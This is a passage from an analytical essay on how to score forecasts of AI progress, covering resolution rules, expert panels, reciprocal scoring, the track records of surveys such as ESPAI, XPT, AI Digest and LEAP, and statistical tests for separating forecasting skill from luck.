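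LEAP's criteria don't mention the prize, so a plain statement from the institute that AI has found a solution should be enough, but a statement that the problem is "apparently" settled may not be. If LEAP's organisers wait for the prize, the 2027 question will resolve "no", more than a year after the proofs. An expert who gave 95% for 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.0025 if the question resolved "yes" and 0.9025 if it resolved "no". The criteria also don't specify whether a report in 2029 about a proof from 2026 would change the 2027 answer.

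Metaculus' question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter and also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents did the Navier–Stokes work under the direction of mathematicians at OpenAI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. The same proof could easily meet LEAP's criteria but not Metaculus'.

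Question writers can reduce this problem by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. For example, a Metaculus question on whether AI will solve the next Millennium problem (isinlor, 2020) stops accepting forecasts at the end of 2029 but isn't due to resolve until the end of 2034.

### Voiding, panels and partial answers

When OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework in April 2025, AI Digest voided its question about whether OpenAI would raise the persuasion risk level. Voiding a question does no harm if the reason for voiding it is unrelated to the answer. But suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40% chance of a rise, and that a company would drop the category half the time if a rise was coming and never otherwise. The forecaster then does best by reporting 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, because only questions that aren't voided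 are scored, which is another case of the forecaster's dilemma. Disputes also tend to arise when a system has almost met a criterion or only just met it, so an organiser who voids every disputed question will remove mostly close calls.

An expert panel always produces an answer, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's verdict. If each of five members independently has a 60% chance of voting "yes", the majority will vote "yes" 68% of the time. Even a forecaster who knows exactly what the AI system did, and how divided mathematicians are about it, should still report 68%. Panel members should also come from outside the group of forecasters, so that the people being scored don't supply the answer. LEAP's organisers plan to use outside experts for several questions, but if no suitable study of work hours is available, they will fall back on an estimate by LEAP's own panel of forecasters.

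The panel can instead state a probability r that the milestone was reached. The scorer gives the "yes" score a weight of r and the "no" score a weight of 1 − r. For the Brier score this equals

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

This method averages the score over possible truths, as in Naveau and Bessac, using the panel's probability r that the milestone was reached. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the value they expect r to have, which equals their own probability for the milestone if they trust the panel to be calibrated. Scoring against r also avoids treating a narrow judgement as certain. If r is 55%, a forecast of 90% scores 0.37, but rounding r up to "yes" would give the same forecast an almost perfect 0.01. The panel should choose r without seeing the forecasts.

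When only the date is in dispute, the scorer can treat it as an interval. Suppose the system that reached A and B's milestone in October 2026 used an adapted set-up, and the first success in the standard set-up came at the start of 2028.

| Ruling | A's log score | B's log score | A's CRPS (years) | B's CRPS (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 4.70 | 3.08 | 2.19 | 3.19 |
| Start of 2028 | 2.04 | 2.85 | 0.99 | 2.38 |
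| Some time between the two | 2.97 | 2.96 | 1.58 | 2.77 |

For the last row, the log score uses each forecaster's average density over the interval, and the CRPS is an average over the possible dates. Lower is better, so A wins on the CRPS whatever the ruling. On the log score, the winner depends on the date chosen, and using the interval gives almost a tie. Averaging the log score over the interval would put B ahead, with 2.96 against A's 3.24, because A gave the earliest dates so little probability. Scoring the average density is safer when nobody can say which dates within the interval are more likely. It also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, as long as the interval doesn't depend on their forecasts.

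Publishing a table like this for every plausible ruling shows readers which results hold whichever ruling is used. A prize has to be awarded under one ruling, though, and if the organiser picks it afterwards, forecasters will argue for the one that favours them. The organiser should name a main ruling procedure before the question opens, and publish the scores under the other rulings alongside the main scores.

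### Scoring forecasters against each other

Organisers cannot check the outcomes of some questions for decades, if ever. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for such cases. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and scores each person on how well they predict the other group's median. If everyone has similar evidence and expects the others to aim for the truth, each person's best prediction of that median is their own honest estimate.

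This argument fails when forecasters have private evidence. Suppose public evidence points to 2040 for some milestone, and each forecaster also has private evidence that is just as informative. One forecaster's private evidence points to 2032, so their best estimate is 2036. The others' private evidence probably points to about 2036 too, which would put their honest estimates at around 2038, so the first forecaster does best by reporting 2038. If the others reason the same way, the best report becomes 2039, and if everyone keeps going, they all end up reporting 2040 regardless of their private evidence. Real forecasters probably stop after a step or two, but their reports are still drawn towards conventional opinion.

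LEAP uses a related method in its question, described earlier, about what share of the panel will choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress in 2030. Those panelists will have seen what happened, which ties their answers more closely to events than reciprocal scoring does. But the question is easy to misread, and the institute itself misread it at first in its own report.

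In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three questions that the report had mixed up. Consider an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress:

- Asked directly for the chance of rapid progress, the expert answers 23%.
- Asked for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, the expert has to allow for the panel's mistakes. If the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time when progress was rapid and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the answer is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.
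- Asked what share of panelists will choose "rapid", which was the actual question, the expert has to average over two very different futures. If the share would be 86% with rapid progress and 20% without it, the best answer is 35% under squared error, which titotal says LEAP uses. Under absolute error it would be 20%.

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Since nobody knows how many others did, correcting the report's wording couldn't reveal what the panelists had meant.

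The institute defended the design, saying that it wanted questions it could score and that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid. Karger, one of the report's authors, added that a panelist who would call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what the others will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

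titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but replies that a single question can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% might expect an even chance of rapid progress and a reliable panel, or might think the panel will choose at random. titotal would ask for the chance of rapid progress directly, then for the panel's most likely verdict, and then for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. The institute could score the second answer in 2030, and the third if progress does turn out to be rapid. The first would remain unscored, but it is the one most readers want to know.

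## How have distributional forecasts of AI progress scored so far?

Besides the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, seven sets of AI forecasts have resolved far enough to judge. The results are hard to compare because Metaculus published a CRPS for whole distributions, while the other organisers mostly published medians, the probability forecasters gave to the actual outcome, or the share of intervals that contained it. The most common error was expecting benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, although some forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred.

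### Records from before 2025

The three oldest forecast records had been scored by 2023, when companies had not yet trained models to reason at length before answering. They are therefore more useful for showing how forecasters go wrong than for judging how well today's forecasters would do.

The oldest forecasts come from the 2016 ESPAI. Of its 32 milestones, 10 had arrived, against about 9 expected. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) puts the plausible number of arrivals between 7 and 15. It gives a Brier score of 0.19, slightly better than the 0.21 quoted earlier from another version of the analysis.

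That score is less impressive than the match between 10 and 9. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers were about right on how many milestones would arrive, but only a little better than that uniform forecast at predicting which ones. Levermore draws a more favourable conclusion because he compares their forecasts with the same forecasts shuffled at random among the milestones, which scored worse, at 0.31.

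Levermore also tested whether the experts' forecasts were too early or too late overall. Stretching or shrinking the forecast times by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27. Stretching them by a factor of 1.2 worsened it to 0.25, while shrinking them by 1.2 gave 0.21. He takes this as a modest reason to distrust timelines that differ from the experts' by more than a factor of 1.5. But his rounding may explain much of the effect. He checked the milestones 5.5 years after the survey, and most had a forecast probability at exactly five years. Stretching five years to six moves that forecast past the 5.5-year cut-off, so a milestone's probability can fall from 50% to 10% in one step.

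By subject, AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

Metaculus reviewed its own AI questions in 2023. The 88 continuous questions drew 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. Metaculus rescaled each question's range of answers to run from 0 to 1, so the CRPS is the average Brier score over all thresholds in the range. It compared the community forecast with the site's second aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records and then extremises the result.

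| | Community forecast | Extremised aggregate | Uninformed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, 88 continuous questions | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |
| Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.250 |

The uninformed guess is a flat distribution in the first row and 50% in the second. The community forecast improved on it by 44% for continuous questions and 17% for yes-or-no ones. Metaculus resampled the continuous questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that the community would score as poorly as the flat forecast through bad luck. But a flat forecast is easy to beat. It would average 0.167 if outcomes were equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. It actually scored 0.172, which suggests that the question writers' ranges contained almost no information about where the answers would be.

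Critics had called the yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. Metaculus replied with a simulation showing that, even if the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score on 64 questions would be worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence, but it shows only that the forecasts could have been calibrated. The sample may also have over-represented early arrivals (see the discussion of unresolved milestones).

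Extremising improved the community's forecasts on yes-or-no questions but worsened them on continuous ones. On the continuous questions, the extremised aggregate kept 91% of the community's gain over a flat forecast under the CRPS and 87% under the log score, where it scored 0.842 against the community's 0.969 (higher is better). A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst continuous questions. Extremising made those distributions even narrower, which the log score penalises more heavily than the CRPS does.

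The third old record is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave distributions for the best score on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, they expected 12.7% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. The best model scored 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Steinhardt reported that summer that both scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated panel would have two or more such misses about 5% of the time. On a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference, progress was slower than forecast.

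### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group put on what happened in four AI questions:

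| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters more so. Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave the four outcomes a joint probability about 65 times as large as the superforecasters did. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent, but all four outcomes resulted from the rapid improvement of language models. If the four are treated as one question of average difficulty, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

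The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected faster technical change in general. Experts on both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

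Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The result doesn't support predicting no change in AI benchmarks, because that rule would have done very badly on the four questions above. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and weak evidence suggested that the median beat the no-change rule.

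The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. It had hoped to use accuracy to judge whose views about catastrophe to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

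### The December 2024 survey and open problems in mathematics

In December 2024, ESPAI asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median forecast as about 2054. AI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

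How surprised the researchers should have been depends on the early part of their distribution, which a 30-year median doesn't determine. If the chance of a solution was the same every year, that median implies about a 4% chance of one by September 2026. A gamma distribution with the same median, and the shape that fit the survey's answers about high-level machine intelligence, implies about 1%.

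The 2016 round looks much better than this, but the comparison is unfair because Levermore scored 32 milestones, including 22 that had not happened, whereas people notice the open-problem question because it resolved so early. Judging the 2024 round by that question alone would again be selecting by outcome. A proper comparison would score every milestone in the 2024 survey at a common cut-off date.

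The wording of the milestone also made an early arrival more likely than many researchers may have realised. The milestone is reached the first time AI succeeds on any such problem, and developers can try many. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list several successes from 2026, including a disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. They then gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, chosen for difficulty and mathematical interest, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. A 3% chance on each of 100 independent problems gives a 95% chance of at least one success. A researcher could therefore have been right that AI would fail on most hard problems in 2026 and still have been wrong by decades about the date of the first solution.

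### The AI Digest 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and X, to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They were unusually bullish, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. On numerical questions, they could add an 80% interval, and Epoch AI reports how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
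|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

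Together, 702 of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, or 77.5%. This is surprisingly close to 80%, given how narrow people's intervals usually are. It is weaker evidence of calibration than 906 independent intervals would be, because there were only seven outcomes and everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same one. Perhaps only the more careful respondents gave intervals. The OSWorld figure probably uses the 66.3% score that Epoch AI first reported, and coverage is likely to be lower with the corrected score.

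The median was almost exact on FrontierMath, yet fewer intervals contained the outcome there than on SWE-Bench Verified, where the median was seven points too high. The survey's timing explains this. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the FrontierMath record jumped from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the median before the announcement about 30 points below the final result, and the median afterwards about 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% therefore combines forecasts from one group that was far too low and another that was somewhat too high, and neither group was as accurate as the combined figure.

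On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions invites scrutiny. The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's growth rate to that figure gives a forecast of about $21.8 billion, which removes about half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had extrapolated two- or threefold growth.

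On the same logarithmic scale, the forecast of public concern was less accurate than the revenue forecast. It was more than three times the actual value, while the revenue forecast was a little over half the actual value.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. All three levels rose, so the median forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Many respondents doubted that models would help novices produce CBRN weapons, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met that standard.

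As in the persuasion tournament, short-range accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-range views to believe. On the benchmark questions, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### LEAP's forecasts against outcomes

LEAP's panelists forecast the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The first date has passed, and the forecasts for the other two can already be partly scored because a record can only rise. Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026, so the outcomes for 2027 and 2030 will lie between 94% and 100%.

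The table uses the median quartiles that Murphy and colleagues published. It gives twice the average pinball loss, which approximates the CRPS, in percentage points.

| Forecast for the end of | Group | Quartiles | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Experts | 23.3%, 31%, 41.3% | 40.7% | 6.2 |
| 2025 | Public | 20%, 27%, 35% | 40.7% | 10.9 |
| 2027 | Experts | 38%, 55%, 70% | 94% or more | 34.3 to 40.3 |
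| 2027 | Public | 28%, 38%, 50% | 94% or more | 51.7 to 57.7 |
| 2030 | Experts | 51.6%, 75%, 93% | 94% or more | 13.9 to 19.9 |
| 2030 | Public | 36%, 50%, 65% | 94% or more | 38.8 to 44.8 |

For 2025, a forecast that the record would stay at the 19% shown to panelists would have scored 21.7, much worse than either group. The outcome fell just inside the experts' 50% interval and above the public's, and more than three-quarters of the experts gave medians below the outcome. For 2027 and 2030, the outcome will be above all the quartiles of both groups. The experts' 50% intervals therefore contain one of the three outcomes and the public's contain none, but all three dates are for the same benchmark, so they are closer to one test than to three.

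The experts' 2030 forecast scores better than their 2027 forecast. A record of 94% is just above the upper quartile for 2030, so the median expert gave nearly a 25% chance to a result at least that high. A beta curve fitted to the 2027 quartiles puts that chance at only about 1%. The experts thought it quite possible that AI would nearly solve the benchmark by 2030, but they were far too confident that it wouldn't do so by 2027.

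The test changed in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the test's maintainers corrected 123 of the 300 problems in June 2026 and removed another five. If the official answers to all 128 had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 57% on the old version. Many of the errors were presumably less serious. Still, part of the rise from 40.7% to 94% must come from these repairs, which the panelists could not have foreseen. LEAP's organisers could estimate the size of that part by rerunning a model from late 2025 on the corrected problems.

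On the Millennium Prize question, the median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. If the organisers rule that the 2026 proofs count, the median 2027 forecast would get a Brier score of 0.81. The most optimistic tenth of the experts gave at least 44.5% for 2027, which would score 0.31 or better. Many panelists who gave low forecasts were factoring in the Clay institute's two-year wait before it awards a prize, so some of those forecasts did not reflect low expectations of AI.

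On another resolved question that Todd reports, most panelists expected generative AI to assist with 4% of US work hours at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Panelists were working from a 2% baseline, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised method, use grew by about 40% rather than doubling as they expected, so they underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth.

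The two groups disagree about driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, so that question will be a better test of them. The experts' median quartiles are 2.3%, 7% and 15%, and the superforecasters' are 1%, 2% and 4.2%. On pinball loss, the superforecasters will score better if the share is below about 5.5%, and the experts will score better if it is higher.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

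Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours. AI systems reached that level in April.

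The review mostly compares medians with outcomes, so it provides limited evidence about the distributions. A calibrated forecaster expects outcomes to exceed the median half the time. In Todd's own forecasts for LEAP, three of five outcomes were inside his interval or on course to be, and he describes his other two forecasts as much too slow. If these were the 50% intervals that LEAP normally collects, a calibrated forecaster would expect to capture two or three of the five outcomes. Todd's distributions may therefore have been reasonable, even though his medians were mostly low.

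Checking forecasts before their end date also biases the list towards those that were too slow. In October 2026, a forecast of $90 billion for the end of the year was already too low, while Todd's own median of $225 billion could not be shown to be too high until the year ended.

Todd probably gives the wrong year in one of his most striking comparisons. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. But LEAP's questions covered 2025, 2027 and 2030, and its median expert gave 31% for 2025. If Todd's 32% was also for 2025, it was about 9 points too low, rather than the 62 points it appears to be when compared with the September 2026 record.

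Even with these corrections, the direction of Todd's conclusion holds for benchmarks and revenue. He adds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. On LEAP's Millennium question, for example, some panelists with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would have the result within a year and a half. OpenAI solved that problem 20 months after he made the remark. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it. Those who gave it no weight discarded useful evidence, although one such success doesn't establish that executives' statements are reliable.

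### Forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, compared its figures for 2025 with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July 2026. The estimate depends on the method of averaging, since giving each category of prediction equal weight yields 58% to 66%, while giving each individual prediction equal weight yields a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their grading can't test calibration, because a scenario describes one possible future without a probability distribution. Todd notes that the scenario represented its authors' most likely outcome, which came earlier than their median.

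Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Some forecasts for FrontierMath were also too fast. The prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* at one point put 59% on a score above 50%, and only 12% on the 40% to 45% range that contained the outcome. An even spread over its six ranges would have put 17% there. In May 2025, an employee of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, thought a forecast of 75% would be reasonable. He later decided he had read too much into o3's jump.

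Most of the other forecasts that proved too fast concerned physical technology or the public's reaction to AI, such as those of robotics in the 2016 ESPAI, computing power in the tournament that Prieto analysed, and public concern in the AI Digest survey. SWE-Bench Verified is an exception, since it tests software engineering, which is among the things AI does best. Respondents expected its score to approach 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had once they began to climb. It stopped at 81%, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why.

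### How much does one shared surprise explain?

This list contains fewer independent misses than it appears to, because several concern mathematics. MATH appears in two of the records, and the olympiad, FrontierMath, the Millennium Prize Problems and ESPAI's open-problem question are also about mathematics. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly language models would learn mathematics would have missed low on all of them. The o3 announcement moved the median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points at once, which shows how strong such a common cause can be.

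Todd describes a similar common cause for forecasts made in early 2025. AI capabilities had begun to improve faster in 2024, and nobody knew whether this would last. His own forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, so they were too low together, but they would have been too high together if progress had slowed again.

This explains why the misses within one period agree. It doesn't easily explain why forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, Prieto's tournament, the persuasion tournament and LEAP. Those forecasts date from 2019 to 2025, and several separate surprises should sometimes have gone the other way. The periods overlap, so these are fewer than four independent tests, but together they make a lasting bias on benchmarks more likely than bad luck alone. Todd describes one possible source of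 this bias. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so he expected scores to keep rising by a few points at a time. Many LEAP panelists seem to have made the same mistake in their forecasts for 2027.

The bias doesn't seem to affect all forecasts about AI. Moving every forecast towards faster progress to correct it would have made the forecasts of public concern and computing power worse. For benchmarks, someone who was unsure which of two trends would continue should have given substantial probability to both, even if that made the interval very wide. LEAP's three quartiles are poorly suited to expressing this, because a forecast with one peak at 40% and another at 90% can have the same quartiles as a forecast with a single broad peak between them.

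## How many questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

LEAP's experts outscored the public on all three FrontierMath dates, but those dates concern a single benchmark. Before trusting one group over another, a reader needs to know how often one of two equally good forecasters would get such a lead by luck. This can be calculated with standard arithmetic if the questions are independent, but AI questions mostly aren't. That dependence matters far more than the choice of statistical test.

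### Comparing two forecasters

The scorer subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each question. This removes much of the effect of the question's difficulty, since it affects both scores. If the n differences have an average d and a standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is s/√n. Luck is an unlikely explanation when d is more than about two standard errors from zero.

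MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how slowly the effect of luck shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, one forecaster knows this, and the other is always 10 percentage points off. The better forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

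The advantage grows with the square of the disagreement, so large disagreements take far fewer questions to settle. The table assumes that one forecaster is exactly right, that events are close to 50% likely, and that the scorer wants an 80% chance of finding a lead of about two standard errors.

| Typical gap between the two probabilities | Expected Brier advantage | Independent questions needed |
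|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 785 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 87 |
| 40 points | 0.16 | 49 |

MacKay won a football prediction contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by a margin of 0.002, and attributes the win to luck. Winning a large contest is weak evidence of skill, because among 100 equally good forecasters with independent scores, the luckiest will typically finish about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

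Weather forecasters have to adjust the standard error because their cases overlap. Five-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday have four days in common, so if one model does badly on the first it will probably do badly on the second. The usual remedy is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Its statistic is

t = √n × d / σ, with σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₖ₋₁),

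where k is the lead time in days, γ₀ is the variance of the daily score differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart. Lerch and colleagues explain that for ideal forecasts the dependence should vanish after k − 1 days, which is why the sum stops there. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) uses the same cut-off. If the two forecasters are equally good, t follows a standard normal curve in large samples.

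The bootstrap does a similar job by simulation. A computer draws n questions at random from the n real ones, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and calculates the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval for the true difference. The computer has to draw whole questions, because if it drew daily forecasts, someone who updated 300 times on one question would appear to have 300 results.

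Both methods can fail badly when the informative outcome is rare. Suppose A and B issue their usual forecasts for five separate milestones, and none has arrived by the start of 2028. On the censored log score, A leads by 0.17 on every question. The differences don't vary, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is infinite and every bootstrap sample gives the same lead. Yet B's forecasts gave a 30% chance of no arrivals, and A would have lost 1.62 if a single milestone had arrived in October 2026.

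*Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a general version of this for interval forecasts. As long as no outcome falls outside the intervals, the scores differ only because the widths do, and the test favours the narrower forecast. This can still happen when there are a few misses. In one simulation of 250 rounds, the test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples, although fewer than one sample in a thousand would have had no misses. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives another example. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, people who say 0% will have the better record until it happens, which takes 50 years on average.

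### Why forty questions may be worth three

One faster trend can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, as it did when several of Todd's forecasts proved too low. A forecaster who expected the trend will beat a more cautious rival on most of those benchmarks.

If each pair of score differences has an average correlation r, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent questions. The effective sample size is therefore

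n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 40/12.7, or about 3. Adding questions hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r. A thousand questions with the same correlation would still give only 3.3.

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, an ordinary test at the 5% level, which ignores the correlation, would declare one of two equally good forecasters better about 64% of the time. The shared surprise moves all 40 score differences in the same direction, so it changes their average without adding to the scatter used to calculate the standard error. For the same reason, nobody can estimate the correlation from the results of a single period. A lucky guess about the trend looks the same as real skill until the trend has had several chances to change.

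The relevant correlation is between score differences on different questions, and it depends on which forecasters are being compared. Two forecasters who agree about the overall pace of progress but disagree about which benchmarks will move could have nearly independent score differences. If one expects fast progress and the other slow, they are in effect betting on the same disagreement in every question.

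Reusing the same questions also makes results less independent. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, each pair using a standard and a higher-reasoning version of the same model. The higher-reasoning version won every time, which would have a probability of 1 in 256 if each result were an independent coin toss. Metaculus warns that the results weren't fully independent, since all the bots answered the same questions. Higher reasoning probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the 1 in 256 figure implies.

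### Resampling in blocks

A weather service may verify a forecast at hundreds of stations, and predicting one storm in the wrong place can cause errors at many of them for several days. Verifiers therefore group cases that may share an error. They average the score differences over all stations for each day, then bootstrap blocks of consecutive days instead of single cases. The blocks have to be longer than the typical weather pattern, so that errors in one block are only weakly related to errors in the next. A year of daily forecasts still provides dozens of blocks.

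For AI, a block could be a family of benchmarks, a generation of models or a calendar year. Families are easy to define, but a general speed-up affects all of them. Generations are closer to the cause, since a new training method tends to raise many scores together, but companies release models at different times and their generations overlap. Calendar years are the most practical choice because anyone can apply them without argument, though they may be too short if a trend lasts three years.

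Suppose two forecasters answer eight questions in each of five years, and the first leads the second in average log score by 0.30, 0.25, −0.10, 0.40 and 0.15 in those years. The overall lead is 0.20 and the standard error across years is 0.085, so the lead is 2.35 standard errors. The t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from only five years, gives a p-value of 0.08, while the normal distribution gives 0.02. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) notes that the Diebold-Mariano test relies on large samples, and five years is far too few to count as one.

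Another test randomly swaps the two forecasters' names within each block and checks how often the result is at least as lopsided as the real one. Even if one forecaster wins every block, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 6% with five blocks and 3% with six. With calendar years as blocks, the test therefore needs at least six years of forecasts to reach the usual 5% threshold.

An organiser can separate skill from luck better by choosing varied questions than by writing many similar ones. Suppose 40 questions form five families of eight, with a correlation of 0.6 within a family and 0.1 between families. Together they provide as much information as 4.8 independent questions. Adding 40 more questions to the same families raises this to 4.9, while adding them in five new families raises it to 6.5.

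### What should a forecaster have to beat?

A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference that needs no expertise:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score / reference's mean score).

A perfect forecast gets 1, and one that only matches the reference gets 0. Weather services use climatology as a reference, and also persistence, which predicts that the present weather will continue.

The AI counterpart of a persistence forecast is a forecast of no change. For a benchmark, this forecast puts all the probability on the current record, so its CRPS is the number of points by which the record rises. Based on the quartile scores in the previous section, LEAP's median expert had a skill of 71% against this reference on FrontierMath in 2025, and the public had a skill of 50%. To avoid an infinite log score when the record rises, the scorer should spread a small share of the reference's probability,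 such as 5%, over higher benchmark scores.

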